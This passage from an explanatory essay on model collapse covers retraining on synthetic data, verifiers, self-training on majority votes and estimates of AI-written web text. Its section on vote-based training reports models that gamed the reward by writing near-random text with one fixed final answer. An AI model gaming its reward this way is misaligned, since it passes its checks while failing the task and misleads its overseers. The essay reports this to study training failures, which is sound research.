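Dohmatob and colleagues hold the synthetic share constant and let the whole training set grow. In their simplest case, the test error is approximately

σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*².

The first term is the usual error from noise, and it shrinks as the number of examples *n* grows. In the second term, *p* is the synthetic share and *c*² measures how far the synthetic answers are from the real ones on average. This term doesn't contain *n*, so adding more data at the same synthetic share doesn't reduce it. In the rent example, adding more flats averages out the noise, but if one rent in ten comes from a model that undervalues balconies, a larger dataset contains that mistake in the same proportion.

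The table shows the error for *d* = 100, σ² = 1 and *c*² = 1. With these values, the synthetic answers are typically off by as much as the noise in the data, which makes them very poor.

| Examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

With 10% synthetic data, the error has almost stopped falling by a million examples. With 1%, this happens later and at a level a hundred times lower, because the formula squares the share. So the claim that 1% is enough to cause collapse means that more data eventually stop helping, not that the model becomes useless. The formula gives a lower limit to the error for any share above zero, so there is nothing special about 1%. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the same work for a figure of 0.1%.

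The formula assumes that the synthetic share doesn't shrink and that synthetic answers stay a fixed distance from the truth. The first assumption could well hold for web data. The second is more doubtful, because newer models write more of the text each year, and if they make fewer mistakes, *c*² falls and so does the limit. The formula also treats all synthetic data alike, so it doesn't apply when a developer checks answers and removes the wrong ones.

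Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea on the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it on children's stories written by another language model, mixed with stories from a GPT-2 model they had trained earlier. Even with moderate amounts of the GPT-2 stories in the mix, the model improved more slowly as the training data grew. They expected the loss to stop falling eventually, as it did in their tests on handwritten digits, but in the language experiment they saw only the slowdown.

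They also asked whether larger models are less affected. Their theory predicts that larger models are often harmed more when the synthetic data are poor, but that this can reverse once a model has more adjustable weights than training examples. When trained only on synthetic stories, GPT-2 models with 18 and 24 layers had a lower loss than the 12-layer model at first, but a higher loss once the training data passed about 30 billion tokens. A larger model can reproduce its training data more closely, including its mistakes.

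### Where the two results differ

The results are compatible because the researchers used different baselines. After ten rounds of accumulation, the error in the rent example is 0.155. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit with more rounds, and it doesn't. Dohmatob and colleagues compare a mixed dataset with an equally large one of only real data. By that standard, 0.155 is very bad, since 1,110 real flats would have given an error of 0.009.

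A third comparison is with the original 111 flats alone. They gave 0.1, so all the invented rents made the model slightly worse. We'd expect this, since the invented rents contain no information that wasn't in the original data.

*Position* sorted the definitions of collapse in 28 papers into eight kinds. Four of them concern test error, and the accumulation example satisfies only some.

| Model collapse means that … | Has the model collapsed? |
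|---|---|
| the error rises at all | Yes, from 0.1 to 0.155 |
| the error rises catastrophically | Probably not, since it never rises by more than 65%, but papers often don't define "catastrophic" |
| the error grows without limit | No, it stays below 0.165 |
| more data help less than real data would | Yes, ten times the data should have brought the error down to 0.009 |

The other four definitions concern what a model produces: its variety shrinks towards zero, whole groups of examples vanish or blur together, the tail disappears, or it generates things the real data would never contain. A limit on the average error doesn't rule these out. The face generator lost glasses and accessories, which would barely change an average over all faces.

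These differences have led researchers to draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face generator on a fixed set of real photographs plus a growing number of generated ones. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They treated this as a failure because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. In December 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* noted that the field still had no general definition of collapse.

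*Position* argues that a forecast should give most weight to studies whose conditions resemble actual pretraining, where datasets grow, quality improves and old data aren't deleted en masse. On that basis, it predicts some loss of the tail, but no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error. It can't estimate how much of the tail would be lost, and it says the benefit from additional data may change. Rylan Schaeffer and Joshua Kazdan, who lead the paper, also led or co-wrote the main experimental papers in favour of accumulation, so it isn't an independent assessment, though its premise that old data stay available is hard to dispute.

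### How little real data is enough?

The proofs for accumulation hold even as the share of real data approaches zero, as long as the original data stay in the set. It is therefore unclear whether the share matters or only the number of real examples does.

Kazdan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights on different mixtures of real examples from HelpSteer2 and up to tens of thousands of generated ones. Both the number and the share of real examples mattered. On its own, the number explained about 59% of the variation in test loss, and the share explained 34%.

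The effect of synthetic examples depended on how many real ones there were. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic ones lowered the loss, and the best number to add was also around 1,024. With more than 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic data almost always raised the loss. In some cases, a purely real set did better than a mixture with ten times as many real examples. This suggests that a developer with plenty of human data may gain more from removing unchecked synthetic data than from collecting more human data. The threshold of 1,024 comes from one model and one dataset, so it probably doesn't apply to others.

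In 2026, Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported a much more striking finding by Yasser Roudi of King's College London and his colleagues that a single human-made data point can prevent collapse, even if a model generated all the other data. The result is correct for the models in the proof, but it is more limited than it seems.

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, studies exponential families, a group of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. One of its examples is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of calls to a helpline in an hour. Suppose the true average is four. In each round, a model generates 200 hourly counts, and the next model estimates the average from them. The estimate drifts at random from round to round. Without real data, it eventually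 reaches zero and stays there, because a model with an average of zero generates only zeros.

If one real hourly count is also added in every round, as the proof requires, it pulls the estimate back towards four by about half a percent of the gap, while the random variation in the generated counts pushes it away again. More generated counts weaken both effects in the same proportion, so one real count per round is enough however many generated ones there are.

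The two effects balance when the estimate has a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.4, which makes it only as accurate as an average of two real counts. The model no longer collapses to zero, but its estimate of the average may easily be 3 or 5.5. With 201 real counts, the standard deviation would be 0.14. In general, retraining with *m* real counts per round gives an estimate about as accurate as one from 2*m* real counts without retraining.

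The helpline model also has only one number to learn, while a language model has to learn millions of separate facts, and a human-written sentence about one of them teaches it little about the others. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks work under very different conditions from those in their proof. The published version found a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and the group hopes to test larger networks, according to Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026).

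Supplying more real data in every round has a larger effect. Dohmatob and colleagues found that if every training set contains the same share of real data and the previous model generates the rest, the synthetic data improve from round to round. After enough rounds, larger datasets again reduce the error. But when they simulated this with half of the data synthetic, training on the real half alone gave better results. If real data become very scarce, the error again rises in every round.

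This method also requires the developer to know which data are real, which is difficult for web pages. Accumulation does not require this knowledge, because the developer only has to keep the existing data.

### Models that train on one another

Almost all of this work studies a single model that trains on its own output. In practice, each company's models may also learn from text that other companies' models wrote.

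Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models and their data sources as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first one's output. Stable points in the network may be sources of human data or old models that no longer change. All the other points are models that retrain in every round on new data from the points with arrows leading to them.

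One of their examples has six members. A and B are stable, C learns from both, and F learns from C. D learns only from its own output, and E learns from B and D.

| Member | Learns from | Does it collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | nothing, they stay the same | No |
| C | A and B | No |
| F | C | No |
| D | itself | Yes |
| E | B and D | Yes |

F never sees human data directly, but its error stays bounded because C passes on information from A and B. E collapses even though it has a stable source, because it also takes in data from D, whose error grows in every round, as under replacement. In linear regression, if E gets equal amounts of data from B and D, it takes on about a quarter of D's squared error, because averaging halves the error and squaring turns the half into a quarter. D's squared error grows without limit, so E's does too.

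So a link to good data isn't enough if a model also learns from one that has no such link. Wu and colleagues prove that this alone decides whether a model collapses, by which they mean that it does much worse than it would with the same amount of real data. Their proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods. They assume that all the models are trying to learn the same thing and that the pattern of links stays fixed.

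The large developers look more like C than D, because they all train on human text as well as on each other's output. A website whose owner keeps retraining a text generator on its own articles could resemble D. A developer whose crawler collected those articles in every round would be in E's position. However, the theorem assumes that the proportion of such data stays constant, whereas developers can drop a site once its text becomes obviously bad. Errors that look plausible are harder to remove this way.

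Models can even improve when each one learns from all the others. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studied this case for linear regression, and according to Wu and colleagues' summary of its results, the models can become more accurate but also more alike. One model may have been trained on data that another lacked, and its output passes on some of that information. But if the models become more similar, they are also more likely to make the same mistakes, so comparing their answers becomes a less effective way to find errors.

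## When does training on model output make models more accurate?

The invented rents in the flat example did not help because they contained no information that the original 111 flats lacked. A language model that trains on its own unchecked answers has much the same problem. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) shows that if a model samples answers exactly according to its own probabilities, the changes those answers make to its weights cancel out on average. A single batch may move the weights slightly, but in no consistent direction.

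They also ran five rounds with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that answered 3,000 trivia questions in each round and then trained on its own answers. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the model became more confident, and its confidence became a less reliable sign that an answer was right. Among the fifth of its answers that it was most confident in, the share that were correct fell from 86.7% to 80%. Most of the extra confidence came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from a common sampling setting that leaves out unlikely words. In a single run without either, the model's output didn't become less varied.

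So a model needs something besides its own raw output to become more accurate. A verifier can supply it.

### What a check adds

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 60 are right. A verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones pass. Of these 62, 87% are right. The model wrote all of them, but the verifier's choices add new information, so the next model trains on better answers than the first one gives on average.

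If the verifier accepts 90% of right and wrong answers alike, 54 right and 36 wrong ones pass, and the share stays at 60%. A stricter verifier that accepted only 10% of each would do no better. The ratio between the two acceptance rates decides the result:

odds after checking = odds before checking × (acceptance rate for right answers / acceptance rate for wrong answers).

In the first case, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 4.5 = 6.75, which is 87%.

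| Right before checking | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 20% | 87% |
| 60% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 19% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |

The third row shows a problem with training a model on questions it still rarely answers correctly. On these questions, a verifier that works well on easy ones accepts about four wrong answers for every right one.

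Repeating the process can help further. If the next model gets 87% right and the verifier's mistakes are random, a second round of checking raises the share of right answers among those kept to 97%. But verifiers usually miss certain mistakes consistently. Suppose the eight wrong answers passed because they contain a mistake that the verifier always misses, while it rejects right answers at random one time in ten. If each new model reproduces the mixture it trained on, the share of right answers among those kept falls from 87% after the first round to 72% after the tenth and 48% after the twentieth.

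This case is made up, but it matches a 2025 result by Yi and colleagues, which Sumit and colleagues summarise. Yi's team found that an outside verifier brings early gains, but that these level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable. A weak check may still be useful. *Escaping Collapse*, a theoretical paper on how much curation a model needs to keep improving, builds on boosting, an older technique that combines many barely useful rules into an accurate one.

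The check can also come from a small amount of labelled data. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a filter on examples that a person or a program has labelled as good, and use it to select from each round's output. In the bell curve example, the filter would keep pulling the average height back towards the average in the labelled sample, but it couldn't correct an error in that sample. The proof also assumes that the random error shrinks to zero over successive rounds, so the amount of data still has to grow, though it may grow slowly.

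### How developers bring in outside information

Developers can have a model rewrite web pages, for example by turning a rambling forum post into a clear question and answer. The facts come from the page, and the model supplies the wording. If the page is wrong, the new version will usually be wrong too, and the model may add new mistakes. But a developer can compare the new text with the original, which is easier than checking a claim the model wrote without a source.

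In distillation, the teacher model supplies outside information that the student lacks. Even an older model's output can improve a newer model if the older one is better at a particular task, or if a check removes its wrong answers.

A student model can also acquire traits of its teacher that are unrelated to the content of the training data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes experiments in which a teacher model that preferred owls wrote training data that had nothing to do with them. The student acquired the preference even after researchers had filtered the data, but not when the two models had different base models. A preference for owls doesn't make answers less correct, but the experiments show that checking the content of a teacher's answers doesn't control everything the student learns from them.

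Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a check most directly. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each result with a known answer or tests it. Training then makes the solutions that passed more likely and the others less likely. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, call this the most reliable form of reinforcement learning for language models.

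A simpler method, STaR, keeps the written reasoning that led to a right answer and trains the model on it. If the model can't solve a problem, STaR can also give it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this produces training examples even for problems the model couldn't have solved on its own. The weakness is that STaR checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer also passes.

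### When a model marks its own answers

Answer keys are expensive to make, and many questions don't have one. Researchers have therefore tried using the model's own majority vote. The model answers a question many times, and its most common answer serves as the key.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the standard argument for voting. If each of *N* answers is independently right with probability *p*, the probability that more than half are right is the sum of

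C(*N*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *k*)

over every *k* greater than *N*/2, where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *N*. With *p* = 0.6, a vote among 25 answers has a majority of right ones about 85% of the time. With *p* = 0.4, it does so only 15% of the time. If there are just two possible answers, voting therefore helps on questions that the model usually gets right and hurts on the rest. (If the wrong answers differ from each other, the right one can win with less than half of the votes.)

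*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when the vote is used as a reward signal, training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer to any one question towards 100%, whether that answer is right or wrong.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about seven billion weights, on three collections of problems. At each training step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. The researchers rewarded one version for answers that matched an answer key and the other for answers that matched its most common answer to the problem. They then tested both versions on competition problems from outside the training data.

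Training on votes roughly doubled the model's accuracy at its peak, whichever collection of problems it used. On two of the collections, the model matched the best result of training with the answer key. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,400 problems, it reached 75% of the final performance of training with the key.

After about 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, accuracy began to fall and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had started to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earned the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree with the majority. The version with the answer key kept improving slowly. Accuracy also collapsed after longer training on one of the easier collections.

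*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) contains an example of the same failure. After 846 steps of training on votes, a model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All of its attempts agreed, so it received full reward both times. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three other Qwen models trained on votes, while a method that also used reworded versions of the questions remained stable.

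### Why wrong votes can still help for a while

It is hard to see how voting could double a model's accuracy if it only reinforced the answers the model already tends to give. Wilson and colleagues also cite an earlier voting method that raised a model's majority-vote accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. In their own experiments, a model's majority answer changed from wrong to right about three times as often as chance variation between votes would explain.

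Their explanation is that a model learns from many questions at once. Each update adds up the adjustments from a whole batch, so less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question comes from that question's own score, and the rest comes from the other questions. In one model's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the researchers estimate that the update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

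Suppose right answers should score 1 and wrong ones 0, but random errors flip each score with probability ε. Right answers then score 1 − ε on average, and wrong ones score ε. Training depends on the difference between these averages, which falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε. If errors flip 30% of the scores, the difference is 0.4, so the average update is 40% as large but points in the same direction.

Errors that follow a rule don't cancel out. When the researchers flipped the same fraction of scores but marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, the update no longer pointed in the right direction. Those flips reward short answers, and every question in the batch adds to the effect. Users who regularly reward a pleasant falsehood introduce the same kind of error, unlike users who occasionally click the wrong button.

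In five models from two families, the errors in majority votes showed about as little pattern as random scores. The average update from voting pointed in the same direction as the update from the answer key, within measurement precision, but training with the answer key still gave better final results. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when errors are shared, as with common misconceptions, or when the model trains on the same questions so many times that their errors add up.

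Voting therefore seems to be a way of getting more out of what a model already knows. Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid or delay the collapse in accuracy. One was to set aside 1% of the problems, with known answers, and end the training when accuracy on them peaked. Another was to take the votes from the original model and keep them fixed, so that the model being trained could not raise its reward by changing the majority. Fixed votes worked about as well as updated ones and made training much more stable. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, probably because the majority is more often right on easy problems.

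### Confidence as a filter

A model's confidence is another check that needs no outside information. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, prove that a model can avoid collapse by keeping only the output it is confident about. Sumit and colleagues tried a version of this in their trivia experiment by training the model on the more confident half of its answers. In their only run, the model became even more overconfident.

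The results don't contradict each other, because the proof concerns how errors grow over rounds, while the experiment measured whether confidence matched accuracy. But a confidence filter keeps the mistakes that the model makes with the highest confidence, which are the ones users are most likely to believe.

*ForTIFAI* does the opposite with a method called truncated cross-entropy, which ignores any training token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 90%. In ordinary training, every token can affect the weights. Models tend to write text to which they give a high probability, so the method removes much of what is typical of machine-written text, and developers don't have to know which texts a machine wrote. It doesn't check whether the text is true. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the journal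 *npj Artificial Intelligence* had published the method.

Parker wrote that, with the new method, models could tolerate a proportion of synthetic data more than 2.3 times higher before showing signs of collapse. In the 2025 preprint, however, that number measures how long a model lasted, rather than the proportion of synthetic data. The researchers repeatedly retrained a Llama model with one billion weights on text that the previous model had generated. They then tested it with questions about the original text, counting a score below 75% as failure; guessing would score 50%. With ordinary training, the model failed between the first and second stages, and with the new method, it lasted about three. The preprint's conclusion puts the improvement at 1.7 times and does not explain the difference.

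The results on other tests are less impressive. In the HellaSwag test, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description. Over five stages in which synthetic data accumulated, the Llama model's score fell from 58.5% to 45.7% with ordinary training and from 61.8% to 48.4% with the new method. The new method's score was about three points higher at both the start and the end, so it did not slow the decline.

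Sumit and colleagues also included the method in their comparison. It kept the model's overall confidence close to the right level, but after five rounds accuracy was 56.8%, against 56.7% with ordinary training. Accuracy had hardly fallen in either case, so there was little loss for the method to prevent. Both sets of experiments used models with one to two billion weights, so it is still unclear how much the method would help a commercial model.

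### What selection throws away

A good verifier can make training data more accurate but less varied. Suppose the verifier from the first example checks answers to an equal number of easy and hard questions. The model gets 90% of the easy ones right and 30% of the hard ones, which is 60% overall. After checking, 87% of the remaining answers are right, as before, but only a third of the remaining answers are to hard questions. The next model therefore gets less practice on the hard questions, where it needs practice most. A developer can correct this by generating more answers to hard questions, but this costs more.

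Repeated selection can also remove good ways of solving a problem. Suppose 90% of a model's correct solutions use one method and 10% use another. A verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions that use the first method but only 80% of those that use the second, perhaps because it sometimes can't parse the notation. If each new model uses the two methods in the same proportions as its training data, the second method's share falls to 3.3% after ten rounds and to about 0.03% after fifty. All the solutions are still correct, so an accuracy test on these problems wouldn't detect the loss. Only a problem that the first method can't solve would reveal it. User ratings can have the same effect if people slightly prefer one style.

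A model that loses methods for solving problems can stop learning. Reinforcement learning works by comparing a model's better attempts with its worse ones, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt gets the same score. In one batch of 256 mathematics problems scored against an answer key, Wilson and colleagues found 92 on which the 16 attempts were either all right or all wrong. If a model has lost the only method that works on a problem, every attempt will fail, leaving the verifier no good attempt to select.

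### Which subjects have reliable checks?

Shafayat and colleagues say a task has a generation-verification gap when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Their examples are mathematics, games and tasks with a clear goal. A sudoku takes a while to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute.

| Task | Possible check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem with a known answer | Compare the final answers | A right answer with faulty reasoning |
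| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | A valid proof of a slightly different statement |
| Computer program | Run tests | A fault that no test covers |
| Date or name in history | Look it up in a reliable source | An error in the source, or an outdated fact |
| Cause of a historical event | Ask experts or another model | A persuasive account that the evidence doesn't support |
| Personal advice | Ask people, or wait for the outcome | Pleasant advice that turns out badly |

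A program can check the date of a treaty against an encyclopedia, but it can't settle why an empire fell, and historians may disagree about that. Advice is even harder to check. If someone follows a chatbot's suggestion to leave a job, it may take years to find out whether that was wise, and nobody will know what would have happened if they had stayed.

Where there is no answer key, developers can use a learned reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people would prefer. It can score any answer, including answers about history and advice. But Wilson and colleagues found that, even in mathematics, updates from a learned reward model were measurably worse than updates from an answer key. This was because the reward model favoured the same kind of response on every question, so its errors didn't cancel out.

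Training on checked output may therefore improve models unevenly. A model can get much better at mathematics and programming without becoming more reliable about history, and a rising average score could hide a decline in subjects that few tests cover.

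## Do machine-written errors on the web return in later models' answers?

Most web pages reach a developer without the kind of check that makes training on model output safe. If someone copies a wrong date from a chatbot onto a history blog, the date can return in a later model's answers only if a crawler collects the page, the developer's filters keep it, the model learns the date despite correct pages elsewhere, and someone asks a question that brings it out. Researchers have much better measurements of how much machine-written text goes online than of what happens to its errors.

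### How much of the web is machine-written?

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. The researchers drew 10,000 random pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, the oldest from January 2021.

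Many pages on the web are older than ChatGPT, so the share is higher among recent pages. Of the pages in the July sample with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% showed signs of AI. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that these aren't a random subset of the web. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) instead sampled English pages by the date the Internet Archive first saved them, and classified roughly 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

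In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate from 5.1 million pages in all languages that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. Among pages written only in English it was 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure, although both teams used Common Crawl and the same main detector, only a month apart.

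That detector, Open Pangram, is a small language model that its developer trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. It scores each text, and the researchers set the minimum score for a page to count. Visokay and colleagues also ran pages with English text through a second detector, Binoculars, which measures how predictable the wording is to language models and so tends to make different mistakes from Open Pangram.

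Open Pangram sometimes flags human writing as machine-written. On pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any machine-written text, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. A commercial detector flagged just two of 20,100 pre-2022 pages, which suggests that nearly all of Open Pangram's flags were mistakes. Open Pangram also misses machine-written text. In tests on labelled examples, it caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text but only 36.3% of AI-generated text in other languages.

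These error rates can change a result a lot. If *p* is the true share of machine-written pages, then

share flagged = *p* × share of machine text caught + (1 − *p*) × share of human text flagged.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 English-only pages are machine-written. The detector correctly flags 145 of them and wrongly flags 36 of the other 800, so it flags 18.1% of all the pages, close to the true 20%. In a mixed-language set with the same numbers of human and machine-written pages, it would wrongly flag 228 human pages. If it still caught 145 machine-written ones, it would flag 37.3% of the set. Visokay and colleagues estimated the error rates separately for different kinds of pages and corrected for them, while Pew reported the share of pages flagged.

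The correction probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Pew's version of the test flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If the true share were 32.8%, it would have had to miss more than 70% of the machine-written pages to arrive at Pew's 10%. The teams also counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues left out every page with less than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of the archive. If Pew's sample included many such pages, and few of them contained AI text, its share would be lower. These results suggest that somewhere between a tenth and a third of English pages contain machine-written or machine-edited text, and that the share is rising quickly.

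### From web pages to training data

None of these figures is the share of machine-written text in a model's training data. A page with three sentences counts as much as a page with three thousand words, and developers also train on books, computer code and older crawls. They also discard much of what they crawl, so the machine-written share depends on which pages their filters keep.

| Machine-written pages that the filter keeps | Pages left, human and machine | Machine-written share |
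|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 76 and 12 | 14% |
| 1 in 10 | 76 and 24 | 24% |
| 1 in 5 | 76 and 48 | 39% |

A filter that removes spam might resemble the first row, and one that looks for tidy, well-organised prose might resemble the last.

Filtering may lower the share of machine text in training data if developers favour well-known sites, where such text is less common. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from widely linked sites. AI text was on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least connected, which includes a dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder. It was on about 6% of pages on .edu and .gov sites and 29.5% on .com sites. But the little-linked sites may also be the only ones that cover an obscure subject, so favouring well-known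 sites could leave the model without some rare facts.

A machine-written page isn't necessarily wrong, either. Dolezal and colleagues used a language model to extract up to five factual claims from each website in their sample, and 50 people then looked for evidence for or against them. Months with more AI text did not have a higher rate of false claims (the correlation was −0.19, which could easily be chance), though most of the US adults they surveyed believed that more AI text meant more false claims.

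This is mildly reassuring, but the test could miss a small effect. It compares only 33 months, and a claim counted as false only if the checkers found reliable evidence against it. An invented detail about a village church would probably be marked "not enough evidence". AI-generated or AI-assisted sites did resemble each other more in content than other sites did, by 33% on the researchers' measure. So the web seems to be losing variety, which was also the first loss in many retraining experiments, but it has shown no measurable loss of correctness so far.

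### Do newer crawls train worse models?

In 2024, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues ran a direct test while preparing FineWeb, a large public collection of filtered web text. They trained identical small models on Common Crawl snapshots from different years, one snapshot per model, and gave them all the same questions. Expressions typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", became much more frequent in the crawls after its release, but the models trained on those crawls did not do noticeably worse.

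The result is useful, but the web has changed a lot since then. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 7% of .com pages contained AI text in early 2024, about a quarter of the share in August 2026. Comparing crawls also can't isolate the effect of machine text, because newer crawls cover different sites and contain more recent facts, and some may include the test questions and answers. A stronger test would train one model on unfiltered text from a 2026 crawl and another on an equal amount from the same crawl with the likely machine text removed, then ask both about rare facts that haven't changed for years.

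There is better evidence that models pick up the general character of the web text they train on. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a program trained to tell three filtered web collections apart. It identified the right collection for 89.76% of the original texts, and for 89.15% of texts written by three models, each trained on one of the collections. The collections' distinguishing traits had passed into the models' output almost undiminished. But these traits are differences of style and selection that appear in millions of documents, and a false date on one blog gives a model much less to learn from.

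### A nonsense phrase that models learned

One small error, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", did make it into several models. The real technique is scanning electron microscopy. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two papers from the 1950s. When someone digitised them, the software joined "vegetative" in the left column of print to "electron" in the right. The phrase appeared again in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

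Snoswell and colleagues gave language models passages from the original papers to continue. The early models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. By comparing what is known about the models' training data, the researchers identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

Meanwhile, the phrase had spread in print. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist noticed it in a published paper and pointed it out online in November 2022. Springer Nature retracted that paper in 2024. The publisher Elsevier at first defended the use of the phrase in a different paper, from February 2024. Snoswell and colleagues report that Elsevier later issued a correction, and they counted 22 papers containing the phrase in April 2025.

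This is good evidence for the later part of the path, from the web to models' output. An error on the web very probably entered a model's weights through a crawl, and that model and later ones from more than one company reproduced it. The result fits the expectation that models inherit errors mainly where correct sources are scarce, because few other pages would show how those particular passages should continue. However, asking a model to continue a passage from the corrupted paper makes the phrase easy to elicit, so the test doesn't show that a model would have used it when asked how to photograph bacteria.

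The case does not show a language model introducing an error to the web, because the phrase came from scanning software and a translation slip. It is less certain whether models then helped to spread it. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov, who investigated the papers, suggested to Retraction Watch that a model had picked up the phrase and written it into text that others plagiarised. If so, later models could learn the phrase from that text. But neither investigation proves that this happened with any particular paper, and the Farsi translation slip could explain at least some of them.

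### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

For some languages, machine-made text is a large part of the little that exists online. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) describes how Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia about four years earlier and began by deleting almost all of it, because he believed it could not survive otherwise.

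Other Wikipedia editions have similar problems. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also checked the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated text.

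A translation can also add errors that weren't in the original article. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia editors restricted some people paid to translate articles with AI. Some of the translations replaced sources or added unsourced sentences, and others included paragraphs citing sources unrelated to the subject.

Unlike the microscopy case, this one has evidence for the first step. People published machine-written text without correcting it, and that text makes up a large share of these editions. Crawlers can easily collect Wikipedia, and developers are likely to keep it in their training data because of its reputation. But the counts don't show that any model has got worse at Inuktitut as a result. Showing that would require comparing models trained with and without these articles, or testing successive models on sentences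 that fluent speakers had checked.

Still, the damage is more plausible in a language like Inuktitut than in English, because the training data contains far fewer well-formed sentences to outweigh a bad one. Web-wide estimates of AI text don't help much with such languages. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 17% of pages without English, about half the rate for English-only pages, but more than half of their non-English pages were in languages for which they had no examples to test the detector. A small language could also have a very high share of AI text without much effect on the average.

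### The faster route through web search

A chatbot with web search can repeat an error from a web page on the day the page is published. The program finds pages and adds their text to the model's input, and the model uses that text to write its answer. This happens without any change to the model's weights, so it isn't an effect of retraining, though a user will hardly notice the difference.

The best-known measurements come from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells AI developers data for guarding against falsehoods. Its researchers take ten false claims that are spreading online and test ten or eleven leading chatbots with three prompts for each claim. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes these prompts as an innocent question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread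 it. An audit of eleven chatbots therefore produces 330 answers.

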